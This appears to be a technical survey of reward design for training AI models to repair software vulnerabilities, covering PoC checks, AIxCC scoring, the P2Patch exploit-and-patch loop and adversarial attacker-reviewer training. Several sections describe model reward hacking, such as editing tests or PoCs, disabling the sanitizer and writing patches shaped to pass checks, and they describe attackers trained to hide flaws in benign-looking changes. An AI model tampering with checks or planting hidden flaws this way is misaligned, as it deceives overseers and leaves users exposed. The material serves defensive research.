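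The build comes first because nothing else can run without it. It rules out patches that do not compile, but a successful build is no evidence of a repair because the unpatched parser compiles too.

The original PoC rules out patches that leave the reported attack working, but a single run may not be enough. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, describes a flaw in the Linux service manager systemd that crashed the program only on the second execution. The organisers ran PoCs 100 times by default, while competitors that ran theirs once discarded valid ones. Similarly, a reward based on a single run could accept an unrepaired program. If an attack works in 30% of runs, an unrepaired program survives one run 70% of the time but ten runs only about 3% of the time.

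PoC variants change the payload or reach the faulty code by another route, so they catch patches that fit the original PoC too closely. Fuzzing can generate them, as it did for PatchBench, or a designer who knows the program can write them by hand.

A project's existing tests catch patches that break tested behaviour, so this check is weak when a project has few tests. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), which describes Team Atlanta's patching system, reports that some of the system's agents quickly produced patches that removed a function or returned from it early, and that such patches often passed in projects with few tests. The system submitted the first patch to pass, so these agents would have dominated the results if the team had not run its more reliable agents first. GRPO has no such ordering and reinforces any patch that passes.

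Comparing the patched program's output on benign inputs with that of another version can catch changes in behaviour that no test covers. The other version must be trustworthy, such as one with a manually checked reference patch.

The first three checks concern security and the last two concern behaviour. A reward needs both kinds, because a patch can pass every check of one kind and fail every check of the other. The reward also has to be practical to compute. Builds in the AI Cyber Challenge took between 16 and 492 seconds, so compiling 12 attempts at the slowest project would use about 98 minutes of machine time before any test ran. If the reward requires every check to pass, the verifier can save time by stopping at the first failure.

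### Reproduced, blocked or inconclusive

A verifier might treat the absence of a sanitizer report as a blocked attack. But there is also no report if the patched program failed to build, if the test machine ran out of memory, or if the program hung before it reached the faulty code. *P2Patch* therefore gives each PoC run one of three outcomes:

- Reproduced: the PoC ran and had the forbidden effect.
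- Blocked: the PoC ran on the patched program and did not have that effect.
- Inconclusive: a timeout, failed build, missing harness or similar problem prevented a valid test.

If the verifier counts inconclusive runs as blocked, it rewards patches that break the program. A parser patch that loops forever on every message would be credited with blocking the known PoC and every variant, and so would a patch with a syntax error. Both patches would fail functional tests, but they would still be rewarded unless the reward required those tests to pass.

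The meaning of a timeout depends on the vulnerability. In the AI Cyber Challenge, several flaws in the PDFBox library were infinite loops, which an attacker could use to tie up a server. For these flaws, a timeout indicates that the attack still works, although a slow machine can also cause one after a real fix.

Designers also have to decide how to handle inconclusive runs. Suppose 4 of the 8 attempts in a group are real fixes, but container failures prevent the verifier from testing 2 of those fixes. If the untested fixes receive a reward of 0, each gets an advantage of about −0.6, the same as a bad patch. If they are removed from the group, they have no effect on the update, and the 2 successes among the remaining 6 attempts each get an advantage of about +1.4.

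Li and colleagues, who trained agents to repair code that did not compile, treated failures differently depending on the cause. They excluded an attempt if, for example, its container did not start, the model ran out of context, or the environment caused the final compilation to time out or run out of memory. If the model repeated itself endlessly or made too many tool calls at once, they penalised only the last step. They scored the remaining valid attempts normally. They did not measure the effect of each rule, because in preliminary runs removing any one often made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

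If inconclusive attempts are excluded from scoring, a model could avoid a low score by writing a patch that makes the program hang. To check whether the patch caused the inconclusive result, the verifier can run the unpatched program with the same PoC on the same machine. If the attack still succeeds, the test setup is working and the patch should receive 0. Otherwise, the attempt should be repeated or excluded.

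### Keeping the checks out of the model's reach

A model that can edit every file in the repository can earn the reward without fixing the flaw. In the parser task, it could shorten the PoC to 40 bytes, change the expected result of a unit test or remove the sanitizer option from the build script. If such an edit earns the reward even once, GRPO makes it more likely, whether or not the model planned to cheat.

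The verifier should therefore take only the model's changes to permitted source files, apply them to a clean copy of the project, and add its own PoCs, tests and build settings. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that patches in the AI Cyber Challenge could not modify the functional tests or the harnesses that fed inputs to the program. The verifier should also keep the PoC variants hidden from the model, which could otherwise write a patch that rejects only those inputs.

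Source code can also interfere with the checks. C compilers accept a marker that turns AddressSanitizer off for a single function, so a patch could copy the message byte by byte in a function marked this way. The overflow would remain, but the sanitizer might no longer report it. The competition's scoring guide (AIxCC, 2025) prohibited patches that evade sanitizer detection, such as by starting a separate process to isolate the vulnerability. It also prohibited Java patches from adding or changing a Security Manager, which restricts what a program may do.

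The organisers could audit patches and disqualify teams, but in training the verifier has to detect the evasion automatically. It can search patches for a list of known tricks, but it will miss any others.

### Four patches and three rewards

The parser shows how much depends on the way a reward combines its checks. The known PoC sends n = 200 through the text path. The verifier also has two variants, one that sends n = 65 through the text path and one that sends n = 200 through the binary path. Passing one variant earns half a point for that check. Four attempts produce these patches:

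| Patch | Original PoC | Two variants | Benign output | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rejects only n = 200, on the text path | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: checks the bound on the text path only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| C: rejects every message | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D: checks the bound in the shared routine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only D is a real fix. The next table gives the reward for each patch under three rules, with the GRPO advantage in brackets:

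| Reward rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the original PoC and unit tests pass | 1 (+0.6) | 1 (+0.6) | 0 (−1.7) | 1 (+0.6) |
| Equally weighted sum of the four checks | 0.75 (−0.2) | 0.875 (+0.5) | 0.5 (−1.5) | 1 (+1.2) |
| 1 only if every check passes | 0 (−0.6) | 0 (−0.6) | 0 (−0.6) | 1 (+1.7) |

The first rule gives A, B and the real fix the same reward, so training reinforces all three equally. The weighted sum ranks D first, but B still gets an advantage of about +0.5 because it scores above the group's mean of 0.78. Training then makes B more likely, even though the verifier has run an attack that B fails to stop. The third rule, a full gate, gives B an advantage of about −0.6.

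Changing the weights replaces one problem with another. Suppose the variants count for half the total, the original PoC for a quarter, and the other two checks for an eighth each. B and C then both score 0.75, which is the group's mean, so each has an advantage of 0. With any more weight on the variants, C, which rejects every message, would outscore B, which still handles ordinary messages.

The sum also makes mistakes in the three-outcome rule more harmful. If the verifier counts a failed build as a blocked attack, a patch that does not compile earns 0.5, the same as C. Under the full gate it earns nothing, because the unit tests cannot pass.

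The gate depends on the quality of its checks. Without the binary-path variant, B would pass every check and receive the same reward as D. The gate also makes faulty checks more harmful, because a single test that wrongly rejects D would reduce its reward to 0, whereas the equally weighted sum would remove only part of it.

### When every attempt fails

The main cost of a full gate is that it often gives no learning signal. If each attempt has probability p of producing a real fix, all K attempts in a group fail with probability:

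P(all fail) = (1 − p)^K

When p = 0.02 and K = 12, all the attempts in a group fail about 78% of the time, so roughly four groups in five would contribute nothing to the update. The group would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. At p = 0.2, a group of 12 fails entirely only about 7% of the time.

Partial credit gives a training signal when every attempt fails, but it may reinforce the wrong patches. If the group contains only A, B and C, the weighted sum gives B an advantage of about +1.1. This could help if a model that has learned to check the text path becomes more likely to try the shared routine. But the advantage could also make B so common that the model seldom tries anything else.

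The reward could instead give a quarter point for each check passed in sequence, stopping at the first failure. The order of the checks then determines which shortcut earns more. In the table's order, with both variants required, A and B earn 0.25 and C earns 0.5, so in a group without D, training would reinforce C, the parser that rejects everything. If the unit tests and benign output come before the variants, A and B earn 0.75 and C earns 0.25.

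Li and colleagues ran the closest experimental comparison. They continued training the same partly trained model with either their layered reward (0, 0.5 or 1) or a binary one. The binary reward gave 1 only if the code compiled and a language model judged the repair equivalent to the reference. About 30% of attempts under the layered reward earned 0.5. After training, the layered model repaired 192 of 400 test cases (48.0%) and the binary model repaired 190 (47.5%). The binary model's code compiled slightly less often (84.3% compared with 86.3%), and a smaller share of its individual edits succeeded.

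The strict reward reduced accuracy only slightly in that experiment. But the starting model had already trained for 239 steps with the layered reward, so the comparison does not cover the early phase, when partial credit should matter most. The tasks also involved fixing compilation errors, not vulnerabilities.

The same researchers found a larger gain from changing how credit is distributed within an attempt. A language model scored each step from 0 to 1 for whether it moved towards a repair or gained useful information. For attempts with a positive advantage, each step received a weight:

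weight of step i = s_i / s̄

Here s_i is the step's score and s̄ is the attempt's average score, weighted by the length of each step. For attempts with a negative advantage, the weighting is reversed, so the worst steps get the largest penalty. The scores change how strongly the update affects each step, but not which attempts count as good. With them, accuracy rose from 48% to 53%, and the average number of steps per evaluation task fell from 23.5 to 17.0. The scores have no effect when every attempt in a group fails the gate, because each weight then multiplies an advantage of zero.

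Masud and colleagues describe two other approaches to sparse feedback in general program repair. RePair (2024) trains a critic on execution results to give more detailed scores. Repair-R1 (2025) adds rewards for generating tests and following the output format. Both add signals that a model could learn to score well on without repairing the program.

Choosing suitable tasks avoids that risk. Li and colleagues removed tasks so easy that every attempt in a group would succeed, which would waste the group just as if every attempt had failed. A designer can also postpone tasks that the model never solves, if there are enough others. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, OSS-Fuzz supplies tens of thousands of manually confirmed vulnerabilities. Xiaomi used them to train its model to write PoCs. Using them for repair would also require functional tests for each project.

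### The AI Cyber Challenge's scoring rule

The AI Cyber Challenge is the largest public example of scoring automated repairs by running the patched program. Its score was used to rank competitors, not to train a model, but its designers, like designers of training rewards, had to prevent autonomous systems from earning points with bad patches. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems ran without human help for about 143 hours on C and Java projects. The organisers wrote most of the vulnerabilities, basing them on historical ones, so that the models could not have seen them in training.

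The scoring guide defines the score for each project as:

score = AM × (discovery + repair + report assessment + bundles)

AM is an accuracy multiplier. Discovery earns a team up to 2 points for each vulnerability it demonstrates with a PoC, and repair earns up to 6 points per patch. Both values decline over time to half their maximum at the deadline. Correctly assessing a static analyser's report earns up to 1 point.

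A patch scores zero if it does not apply or build, fails a functionality test, or removes none of the project's known vulnerabilities. There is no partial credit for passing the functionality tests alone.

A bundle links submissions that concern the same vulnerability. A correct link between a PoC and a patch adds half their combined value, up to 4 points, and including the matching static-analysis report adds 3 more. An incorrect link subtracts the bundle's value.

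The semifinal required teams to have their own PoC for each flaw they patched, which disadvantaged systems that were better at repair than discovery. The final instead tested each patch against all teams' PoCs, so rivals' PoCs served as held-out exploits. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) explains that a rival's PoC could defeat a patch and lower the accuracy of the team that wrote it.

The rule also gave credit for repairs that went beyond the known attack. The network proxy shadowsocks contained five similar overflows in one large parsing function. Three teams patched some of these without PoCs for them, in some cases by recognising the repeated pattern and fixing all the instances together. The check was weaker for flaws that only one team found, because patches for them were tested against fewer different attacks.

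Finally, people assessed the patches after the competition. Kim, Min and colleagues point out that a patch therefore had to do more than stop the PoC and pass the tests. Slides from the AIxCC final list 43 of 70 known vulnerabilities as patched (61%), at an average of 45 minutes per patch. DARPA also reported 11 patches for 18 vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such vulnerabilities, 12 of them patched.

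### Patches that passed and were still wrong

To estimate what the automatic checks missed, Zhang and colleagues ran two repair agents on 63 of the competition's vulnerabilities. One was Anthropic's Claude Code, and the other was MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from Team Atlanta's system. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and received the PoC and crash report. Each had three runs per vulnerability and up to three patches per run. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed the automatic checks (the build, the PoC and the functional tests).

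The experts judged 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that passed the automatic checks (37.7%) to be semantically wrong, and 26 of the 57 from MultiRetrieval (45.6%). These rates are close to PVBench's, where 42% of the patches that passed similar checks failed the developers' tests, although here people made the final judgement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, so current models may do better. Many of the researchers had competed for Team Atlanta or helped organise the competition, but they found high error rates in the team's own agent too.

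Better checks could have caught some of the errors. A patch for the image library libavif produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, which comparing output images could reveal. A patch for the archive library Commons Compress turned relative links into absolute ones while unpacking files. Comparing each unpacked link with the original could detect this. In systemd, removing a call that freed memory caused a leak, which some sanitizers can report.

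Other errors are harder to test for. For infinite loops, the agents often added a fixed limit on iterations instead of correcting the condition that kept the loop running. This stops the attack, but it may also cut off processing of a legitimate file that needs more iterations. To detect this, the verifier would need a benign file large enough to exceed the limit.

Some of the competing systems were more accurate. The organisers judged correct 83.8% of Team Atlanta's 37 counted patches, 79.2% of Trail of Bits' 24, and all 11 of Shellphish's. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, but 11 successes are too few to show that the fuzzing made its patches reliable. A system with a true accuracy of 76% would still get all 11 right about 5% of the time.

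The more accurate systems tended to test patches against several PoCs, fuzz the patched program or have a language model review the result. To save time, Team Atlanta tested against one PoC while writing a patch, then against all the available ones before submitting it. Nobody has measured how much each technique contributed, because the systems also differed in their models, budgets and reliability.

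### Does the penalty deter doubtful patches?

The accuracy multiplier was meant to discourage teams from submitting patches that were probably wrong. For each project:

AM = 1 − (1 − r)^4

where r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. At 90% accuracy the team loses almost nothing. At 50% it loses about 6% of its points for that project, and at 40% about 13%.

That is a small penalty compared with the 6 points for a patch. Suppose a team has one correct PoC, worth 2 points, and a doubtful patch with probability q of being right. Ignoring time and bundles, a correct patch raises its score from 2 to 8. A wrong one lowers r to 0.5 and the score to 1.875. Submitting is worthwhile on average if:

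6q > 0.125(1 − q)

This holds for any q above about 2%. Even after three wrong patches, a fourth would need only about a 3% chance of being right to be worth submitting. The formula therefore does little to deter a first patch for a vulnerability, even a very doubtful one. It does more to deter further patches once the vulnerability is fixed, because they can reduce the multiplier without earning more points. Bundles carry a larger risk, but a team can submit a doubtful patch without bundling it.

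The penalty still affected the final ranking. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, but lost 16.3 of them and finished third, 8.7 points behind. Only 31.7% of its 63 counted patches were correct. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to bursts of invalid submissions on one or two projects, probably because the system generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

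Teams were often more cautious than the formula required. The three systems that could submit patches without a PoC limited how many they sent and delayed sending them, in Theori's case by at least 45 minutes. Team Atlanta decided not to submit such patches at all, although Theori got three right this way. The teams may have overestimated the penalty or been unwilling to risk points they already had.

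A training reward could strengthen the deterrent. Suppose a correct patch scores 1, a wrong one scores −c, and submitting nothing scores 0. Submitting then has a positive expected reward only if q is above c / (1 + c). With c = 1, the model should submit only patches that are more likely right than wrong. The single-PoC example corresponds to a c of only about 0.02.

Such a penalty works only if the model can decline to submit a patch. If every attempt must contain a patch, rewards of 1 and −1 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. If the penalty is too large, a model that rarely succeeds may learn to decline every task.

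The competition could also penalise patches that had passed every automatic check, because people reviewed them afterwards. In training, the penalty −c applies only to patches that the verifier rejects. A patch that passes but leaves the vulnerability exploitable still earns a reward of 1, so the penalty gives the model no reason to withhold it.

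## Attacking the patched program to test the fix

A verifier can reject a patch that leaves the program exploitable only if it has an attack that still works, and which attack works depends on the patch. For example, if a patch adds a length check only to a parser's text path, the attack has to go through the binary path. Attacks written before the patch may not include one that works. The verifier can instead treat each patched program as a new target and search it for an exploit.

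*Beyond the Patch* (2026) reconstructs a case where such a search would have helped. PraisonAI, a framework for building AI agents, fixed CVE-2026-40287 by adding a check at two places where it loads tools. The fix missed a third, equivalent place. That vulnerability later received its own identifier, CVE-2026-44334, and its catalogue entry describes it as a bypass of the first patch. Replaying the original attack would not have revealed the third place, because the fix blocked that attack.

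Many repair systems rely on that replay. They give the model a PoC, then accept the patch if the same PoC fails. *P2Patch* calls this the oracle-reuse problem. The model wrote the patch to stop that one exploit, so the exploit's failure is weak evidence that the patch blocks others. *P2Patch* re-tested patches from LoopRepair, an earlier system that accepts a patch if it stops one crashing input. Of 29 accepted patches, 10 blocked every independently written exploit that the official fix blocks, and 13 blocked none of them.

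### The P2Patch loop

P2Patch uses two agents, an exploiter that attacks the program and a patcher that repairs it. A separate program runs all the exploits and tests, so neither agent judges its own work. The agents start from a description of the weakness and the code involved. They have no web access and do not see the CVE number, the official fix or any published exploit.

1. The exploiter has three attempts to write a PoC that works on the vulnerable program. If none works, the run ends without a patch.
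2. The patcher changes the program to stop the PoC, with up to two corrections if the first patch fails.
3. The exploiter examines the patched program, including what changed, and looks for a different exploit of the same vulnerability.
4. If the new exploit works, it becomes a permanent requirement. The patcher must now block both this exploit and the original PoC.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for up to four rounds, or until the exploiter fails to produce a working exploit. The system then replays every exploit it has collected, rejects the patch if an old one works again, and runs regression tests.

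In the parser example, the patcher might first check the length only in the text path. The exploiter would then send 200 bytes through the binary path. If the patch no longer had to block the first exploit, the patcher could move its check to the binary path and reopen the text path. Because the requirement is permanent, the patcher has to protect both paths, and the simplest way is to put the check in `copy_body`.

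Patches that pass these steps go to two human reviewers, who do not know which model or configuration produced them. The reviewers look for lost functions, weakened security checks, tampering with tests and new risks.

### Why "none found" is not proof

The loop resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, a method for constructing programs automatically. A synthesiser proposes a program that handles every example collected so far. A verifier checks the program against a full specification and, if it finds an input on which the program violates it, adds that input to the examples. Some verifiers are complete, meaning they find a violation whenever one exists, so a program that passes a complete verifier is correct with respect to its specification.

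P2Patch replaces the complete verifier with an exploiter agent that has a limited budget, so a patch may still be incomplete even if the agent finds no exploit. Suppose 60 of 100 patches are incomplete and the agent breaks half of those. It finds nothing against the other 70, but 30 of them (43%) are still incomplete.

This happened with CVE-2018-17297 in Hutool, a Java utility library. The flaw let an archive write files outside the target folder. The exploiter's PoC used one route, the patcher closed that route, and the exploiter found no way around the patch. The final patch blocked only one of the five independently written exploits that the official fix blocks. A patch written in a single pass from the description, without any PoC, blocked four. The PoC had led the patcher to focus on one route, and the exploiter missed the others.

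### Two kinds of held-out exploit

The patcher sees every exploit that the loop collects, so those exploits cannot measure how good the final patch is. The researchers therefore wrote held-out exploits by hand and finished them before scoring any patch. Their benchmark has 101 CVEs in Java, C and C++ projects and two kinds of exploit:

- A fix-closed exploit works on the vulnerable program but not on the officially patched one. The benchmark has 324, with at least one for every CVE.
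- A residual exploit works on both, because the official fix left its path open. The benchmark has 66, covering 40 of the CVEs.

Residual exploits let a generated patch score higher than the official one. For the three Usememos vulnerabilities whose official patches failed to stop the attack, Liu, He and colleagues found model-written patches that passed both the PoC and the functional tests.

Residual exploits are also less certain. No official version blocks them at the time of the fix, so their relevance depends on what the researchers judge the vulnerability to include. For 8 of the 14 gaps that developers later closed, the researchers ran the exploit on the later version and it failed.

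The score for one patch is its coverage:

coverage = exploits blocked / (exploits blocked + exploits that still work)

The formula leaves out inconclusive runs. The researchers average coverage over the CVEs, and a CVE without an accepted patch counts as zero.

### What the loop found and what it improved

The main experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as both exploiter and patcher. In 41 of 101 runs, the exploiter broke a patch that had already blocked its original PoC. A system that stopped after the first blocked PoC would have accepted all 41 patches.

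Repairing the first bypass often left others. The exploiter found another bypass in 41%, 37%, 53% and 50% of the runs that reached each successive round. Only 15 and 8 runs reached the last two rounds, so those rates are imprecise, but there is no sign that fixing one more bypass usually completes the repair. In four runs the exploiter was still finding bypasses when the budget ran out.

Something similar happened in work on rubrics, the lists of criteria that language models use to grade answers. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an adversary looked for bad answers that a rubric would score highly, and the system then repaired the rubric. When the adversary attacked the repaired versions, it found a new exploit in 247 of 293 first-round cases.

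*P2Patch* compares three configurations to see which part of the loop helped. The first writes a patch in a single pass from the description. The second adds the original PoC, and the third also adds the search for bypasses.

| Configuration | Fix-closed coverage | Residual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| With the original PoC | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| With the PoC and the search for bypasses | 84.7% | 62.5% |

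The search accounts for most of the gain on residual exploits and a little over half of the gain on fix-closed ones. Adding it raised fix-closed coverage for 10 CVEs and residual coverage for 7, and didn't lower either for any CVE. Both gains were statistically significant, but the gains from adding the PoC alone were not, partly because a working PoC was required and two runs that never produced one earned zero. Nearly all the improvement from the search came in the first two rounds for fix-closed exploits and the first three for residual ones.

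The full loop and the single pass had the same fix-closed coverage for 81 of the 101 CVEs, so the average improvement comes from the other 20. Finding bypasses does not guarantee a better score. For one flaw in Apache CXF, a web services framework, the exploiter found four bypasses, but the final patch blocked only one of two fix-closed exploits, as the single-pass patch had.

The full loop cost an average of $2.09 per CVE, compared with $0.45 for a single pass. The experiments did not test single-pass repair with the same budget, for example by writing four patches and choosing among them, so they do not show that the loop is the best use of the extra money.

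The 41% is an upper bound on how often the exploiter found a substantially different route. The system prompted for a genuinely different exploit and rejected exact repeats of an earlier exploit command, but it had no other automatic check that the exploit was different. Some bypasses may therefore be the same attack in another encoding, though they still show that the patches failed.

Three other models broke their own patches in 31–47% of runs, so the result does not depend on Haiku. GLM 5.2 found the most bypasses and had the highest coverage, 92.1% on fix-closed exploits and 79.5% on residual ones. But each model both wrote and attacked its patches, so the experiment cannot separate skill at attacking from skill at patching.

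### Turning the loop into a reward

P2Patch repairs programs but does not train a model. A training reward based on it could be 1 if the patch blocks every known exploit, survives a new search for exploits and keeps the program's behaviour, and 0 otherwise. This reward would depend on several conditions that the repair procedure does not need.

The verifier would have to run the same attacks on every attempt in a GRPO group. Suppose two of four attempts check only the parser's text path and the other two are real fixes. The exploiter finds the binary-path attack against one of the incomplete patches but misses it against the other. The rewards are then 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the second incomplete patch gets an advantage of about +0.6 although it is no better than the first. The verifier can correct this by taking every exploit found against any one attempt and running it on all four. Both incomplete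 patches then earn 0 and have an advantage of −1.

The exploits would also have to target the right vulnerability. If the exploiter finds an unrelated overflow elsewhere in the parser, a patch that fixes the length flaw would earn nothing. Running the exploit on a program with a trusted reference patch would catch this, because an unrelated exploit would still work there. But an exploit of the length flaw that the reference patch fails to block would work there too, and discarding such exploits would limit the reward to what the reference patch covers. A person or a second check would have to decide these cases.

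Behaviour checks would have to work without human reviewers. In the runs with GPT-5.6-luna, reviewers rejected 26 of the 92 patches that had passed every automatic check, compared with 1 of 99 for Haiku. A training run with the same automatic checks would have given all 26 patches the full reward. A search for exploits cannot detect that a patch has broken the program's normal behaviour, since a parser that rejects every message is very hard to attack.

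The designer would also need to keep some exploits out of training. Once the patcher has trained on the exploits that the search finds, blocking them is no longer independent evidence of a good repair.

Finally, the search would have to be cheap enough to repeat. At $2.09 per run, 12 attempts at one task cost about $25, and one pass through 1,000 tasks at 12 attempts each costs about $25,000. The median Haiku run took 26 minutes. A designer could save money by attacking only the patches that pass all the cheaper checks.

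### Training attackers and reviewers together

The exploiter in P2Patch does not learn. A patcher trained against it for long enough could learn to write patches that this particular exploiter fails to break. Joint training is meant to prevent that by improving both the patcher and the exploiter.

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge et al., 2026) trained attackers and reviewers of code together, using a method called Peer-Relative Policy Optimization (PRPO). The attacker receives a development task and a location where a known type of weakness is possible. It writes a change that completes the task and hides that weakness in the code, rather than attacking a finished patch. In 30% of cases, it must make a harmless change instead. The reviewer decides whether the change is vulnerable but does not repair it, so the results concern detection.

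The attacker's reward is:

R = F × (1 − q)

F is 1 if the change builds, passes the tests, completes the task and contains a weakness that a prepared exploit can trigger. For a harmless change, the exploit must fail. Otherwise F is 0. In the simpler version of the experiment, q is the average confidence that four reviewers place in the correct verdict. With q = 0.25, a weakness therefore earns 0.75 if the exploit triggers it and nothing if it doesn't. On harmless changes, the attacker earns more when the reviewers are suspicious, which gives the reviewers difficult benign examples to learn from.

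The reviewers earn reward for confident, correct verdicts and are penalised for false alarms. The rewards are weighted so that vulnerable and harmless changes count equally overall. Running the code matters because an attacker rewarded by a static analyser could have earned credit for changes that only looked dangerous. In a check of 600 changes, the analyser flagged 18.3% of those that no exploit could trigger.

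Each side has four versions of the model, which share most of their weights. One side stays frozen while the other trains. GRPO compares several attempts by one model, whereas PRPO compares different versions that faced the same change and the same opponents:

A_i = R_i − average reward of the other versions

The method then rescales the advantages over the whole batch. Because each comparison holds the task and opponents constant, an easy task does not make a version look good. Every 50 rounds, the system replaces the weakest version on each side with either a modified copy of a stronger version or a mixture of stronger versions.

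The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reviewer on one web application and tested it on four others. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of vulnerable changes it flagged and the share of harmless changes it passed. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy on unseen applications |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9% |
| Supervised training on security data | 59.3% |
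| Trained against an attacker that does not learn | 60.8% |
| One attacker and one reviewer, both learning | 61.4% |
| PRPO, four of each | 64.8% |

The gain over supervised training is modest, and 64.8% is far below the 87.0% that the same reviewer scored on new examples from the application used in its training. A separate 9-billion-parameter version searched whole repositories for known vulnerabilities. It found 23 of 172, but only 1 of the 31 hardest. The same model found 10 of the 172 after supervised training and 7 without training.

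### A reward for reviewers that repair

*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest closer to patching. An attacker hides a memory error in a maintenance change to one of 14 C and C++ libraries and writes a PoC for it. The reviewer sees the change but not the PoC, and must repair anything dangerous. A grader then runs the PoC on the reviewer's final code, so the PoC serves as a held-out exploit written by an opponent.

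The paper proposes using this result to train reviewers, though nobody has yet done so. The reviewer would earn its reward if the revised program builds and the PoC no longer works, unless it tampered with the sanitizer or reverted the whole change, which would remove the attack together with all the legitimate work. The training data would also have to include benign changes, which could be unaltered commits from the same projects. If every change contained an attack, the reviewer could learn to delete or rewrite code broadly, since that would often remove the flaw.

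Results from existing models support basing the reward on the repaired code rather than the reviewer's verdict. Three reviewers each stopped 85–91% of 1,088 working attacks. GPT-6-Sol failed to stop 100, and in 79 of those it rejected the change but edited the wrong code, so the exploit still worked. A reward for rejecting dangerous changes would have counted all 79 as successes.

Incomplete fixes were especially hard to catch. In one setup, attackers received the official fix for a known bug and submitted a change that looked like it. Changes that left part of the original bug in place made up about nine in ten of the attacks each reviewer missed, but only about half of those it caught.

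The proposed reward still leaves a large shortcut open, because a reviewer can delete only the affected feature without doing a full revert, and the grader does not test whether the repaired code still works. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and propose functional tests as follow-up work. The benign changes need such tests too, because an unnecessary edit can break harmless code.

Grading with a single PoC can also undervalue useful work. In PCRE2, a library for matching text patterns, two reviewers found and repaired a real bug closely related to the planted one. The PoC still worked, so both would have scored zero. That is the right score for the assigned repair, but a designer might want to save the fix for the related bug and evaluate it separately.

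### When the attacker is too weak

A bad patch earns the full reward if the attacker cannot break it. During joint training, the patcher's average reward also rises if the attacker gets worse, so a rising reward does not show that the patches are improving. Pahwa and colleagues therefore measured progress against an outside attacker and against earlier opponents, neither of which changes when the current attacker stops improving.

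Letting the attacker learn raised the reviewer's accuracy from 60.8% to 64.8% in one experiment, although there is no equivalent result for patching. The designer can also give the exploiter advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as more computing time, the reference patch or every exploit found in earlier runs. These advantages make the exploiter more likely to expose a bad patch without making the patcher's task easier.

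The designer should also test the exploiter on patches already known to be superficial, such as those in PVBench that failed the developers' tests, to estimate how many such patches it catches. The next section covers how many it needs to catch for training to favour real fixes.

An exploiter may also refuse to attack. In CyberDual, Claude Sonnet 5 refused on 22% of its opportunities. If the verifier treats a refusal as a failed search, a bad patch earns the full reward. P2Patch rejects the repair when an agent refuses, which is safe for a repair tool but would penalise good patches in training. A training system should treat a refusal as inconclusive and try another exploiter.

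### When the contest becomes too narrow

Both sides may improve at a small part of the problem and neglect the rest. In the parser, the exploiter could keep varying messages on the text path while the patcher keeps refining the check there. Their scores would rise and fall, but neither would learn anything about the binary path.

Pahwa and colleagues found that one attacker and one reviewer did 3.4 percentage points worse than four of each. When they stopped both replacing weak versions and rewarding diversity, accuracy fell by 1.2 points and the attackers used a smaller range of approaches. Permanently requiring patches to block old exploits also helps, because the patcher cannot drop an earlier defence while it adapts to the latest attack.

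Using models from different developers could broaden the testing further. In CyberDual, GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the attacks that Claude Sonnet 5 missed, which suggests that the two models tend to miss different attacks. Using the same model to attack and patch, as P2Patch does, may leave flaws that neither agent finds.

Even with these measures, the contest covers only what the verifier can detect. PRPO rewards attackers only for types of weakness that have a prepared exploit, and CyberDual covers only memory errors. PRPO doesn't reward attacks on flaws that need several steps or a particular program state, however many versions take part.

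### Training a defender also trains an attacker

Joint training produces a better attacker as a by-product. In the PRPO experiment, the share of attacks that both worked and evaded the initial reviewers rose from 19% to 37%. Pahwa and colleagues ran every exploit in an isolated container. They also reply that their attacker does not search for unknown weaknesses, since it is given a place where a known type of weakness is already possible and learns only to hide it. That restriction reduces the risk, but the ability to hide a flaw in an ordinary-looking change would still help anyone who wants to plant a backdoor in an open-source project.

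The reply is weaker for repair, because an exploiter trained to get around patches would learn to attack software that its users believe they have just secured. The exploits it produces can also be sensitive. P2Patch withheld 30 of its 66 residual exploits because the affected projects had not confirmed a fix, and it reported nine open gaps to eight projects.

A designer can avoid part of the problem by training only the patcher. P2Patch needed no specially trained exploiter, since an ordinary small model broke 41% of its own first repairs. If the patcher improves until a fixed exploiter can no longer find its mistakes, the designer can switch to a stronger general model instead of training one to attack. If even the strongest available model misses too many patches known to be superficial, the designer has to decide whether better patches justify training an attacker, and who may have access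 to it afterwards.

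## How training on an imperfect reward produces superficial fixes

Every reward described so far accepts some bad patches, because exploit searches miss some attack routes and test suites omit some behaviour. Training changes how often the model writes each kind of patch, so the initial error rate doesn't determine how the trained model will behave.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a widely used definition of reward hacking. It compares the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with the proxy reward used in training. A proxy is hackable if one version of a model can earn a higher average proxy reward than another but a lower average true reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) applies this definition to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the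 reward. For patches, the proxy is the verifier's reward and the true reward is the share of attempts that are real fixes.

The definition compares whole models, so it cannot classify a single patch. A patch can earn undeserved reward in three ways:

- **An honest but incomplete patch.** The model tries to repair the parser and overlooks the binary path. It would have written the same patch without the reward.
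- **A patch shaped to the check.** The model puts a guard wherever the sanitizer reports a crash, because such guards have earned reward before.
- **Tampering with the check.** The model changes the measurement, for example by editing a test or switching off the sanitizer.

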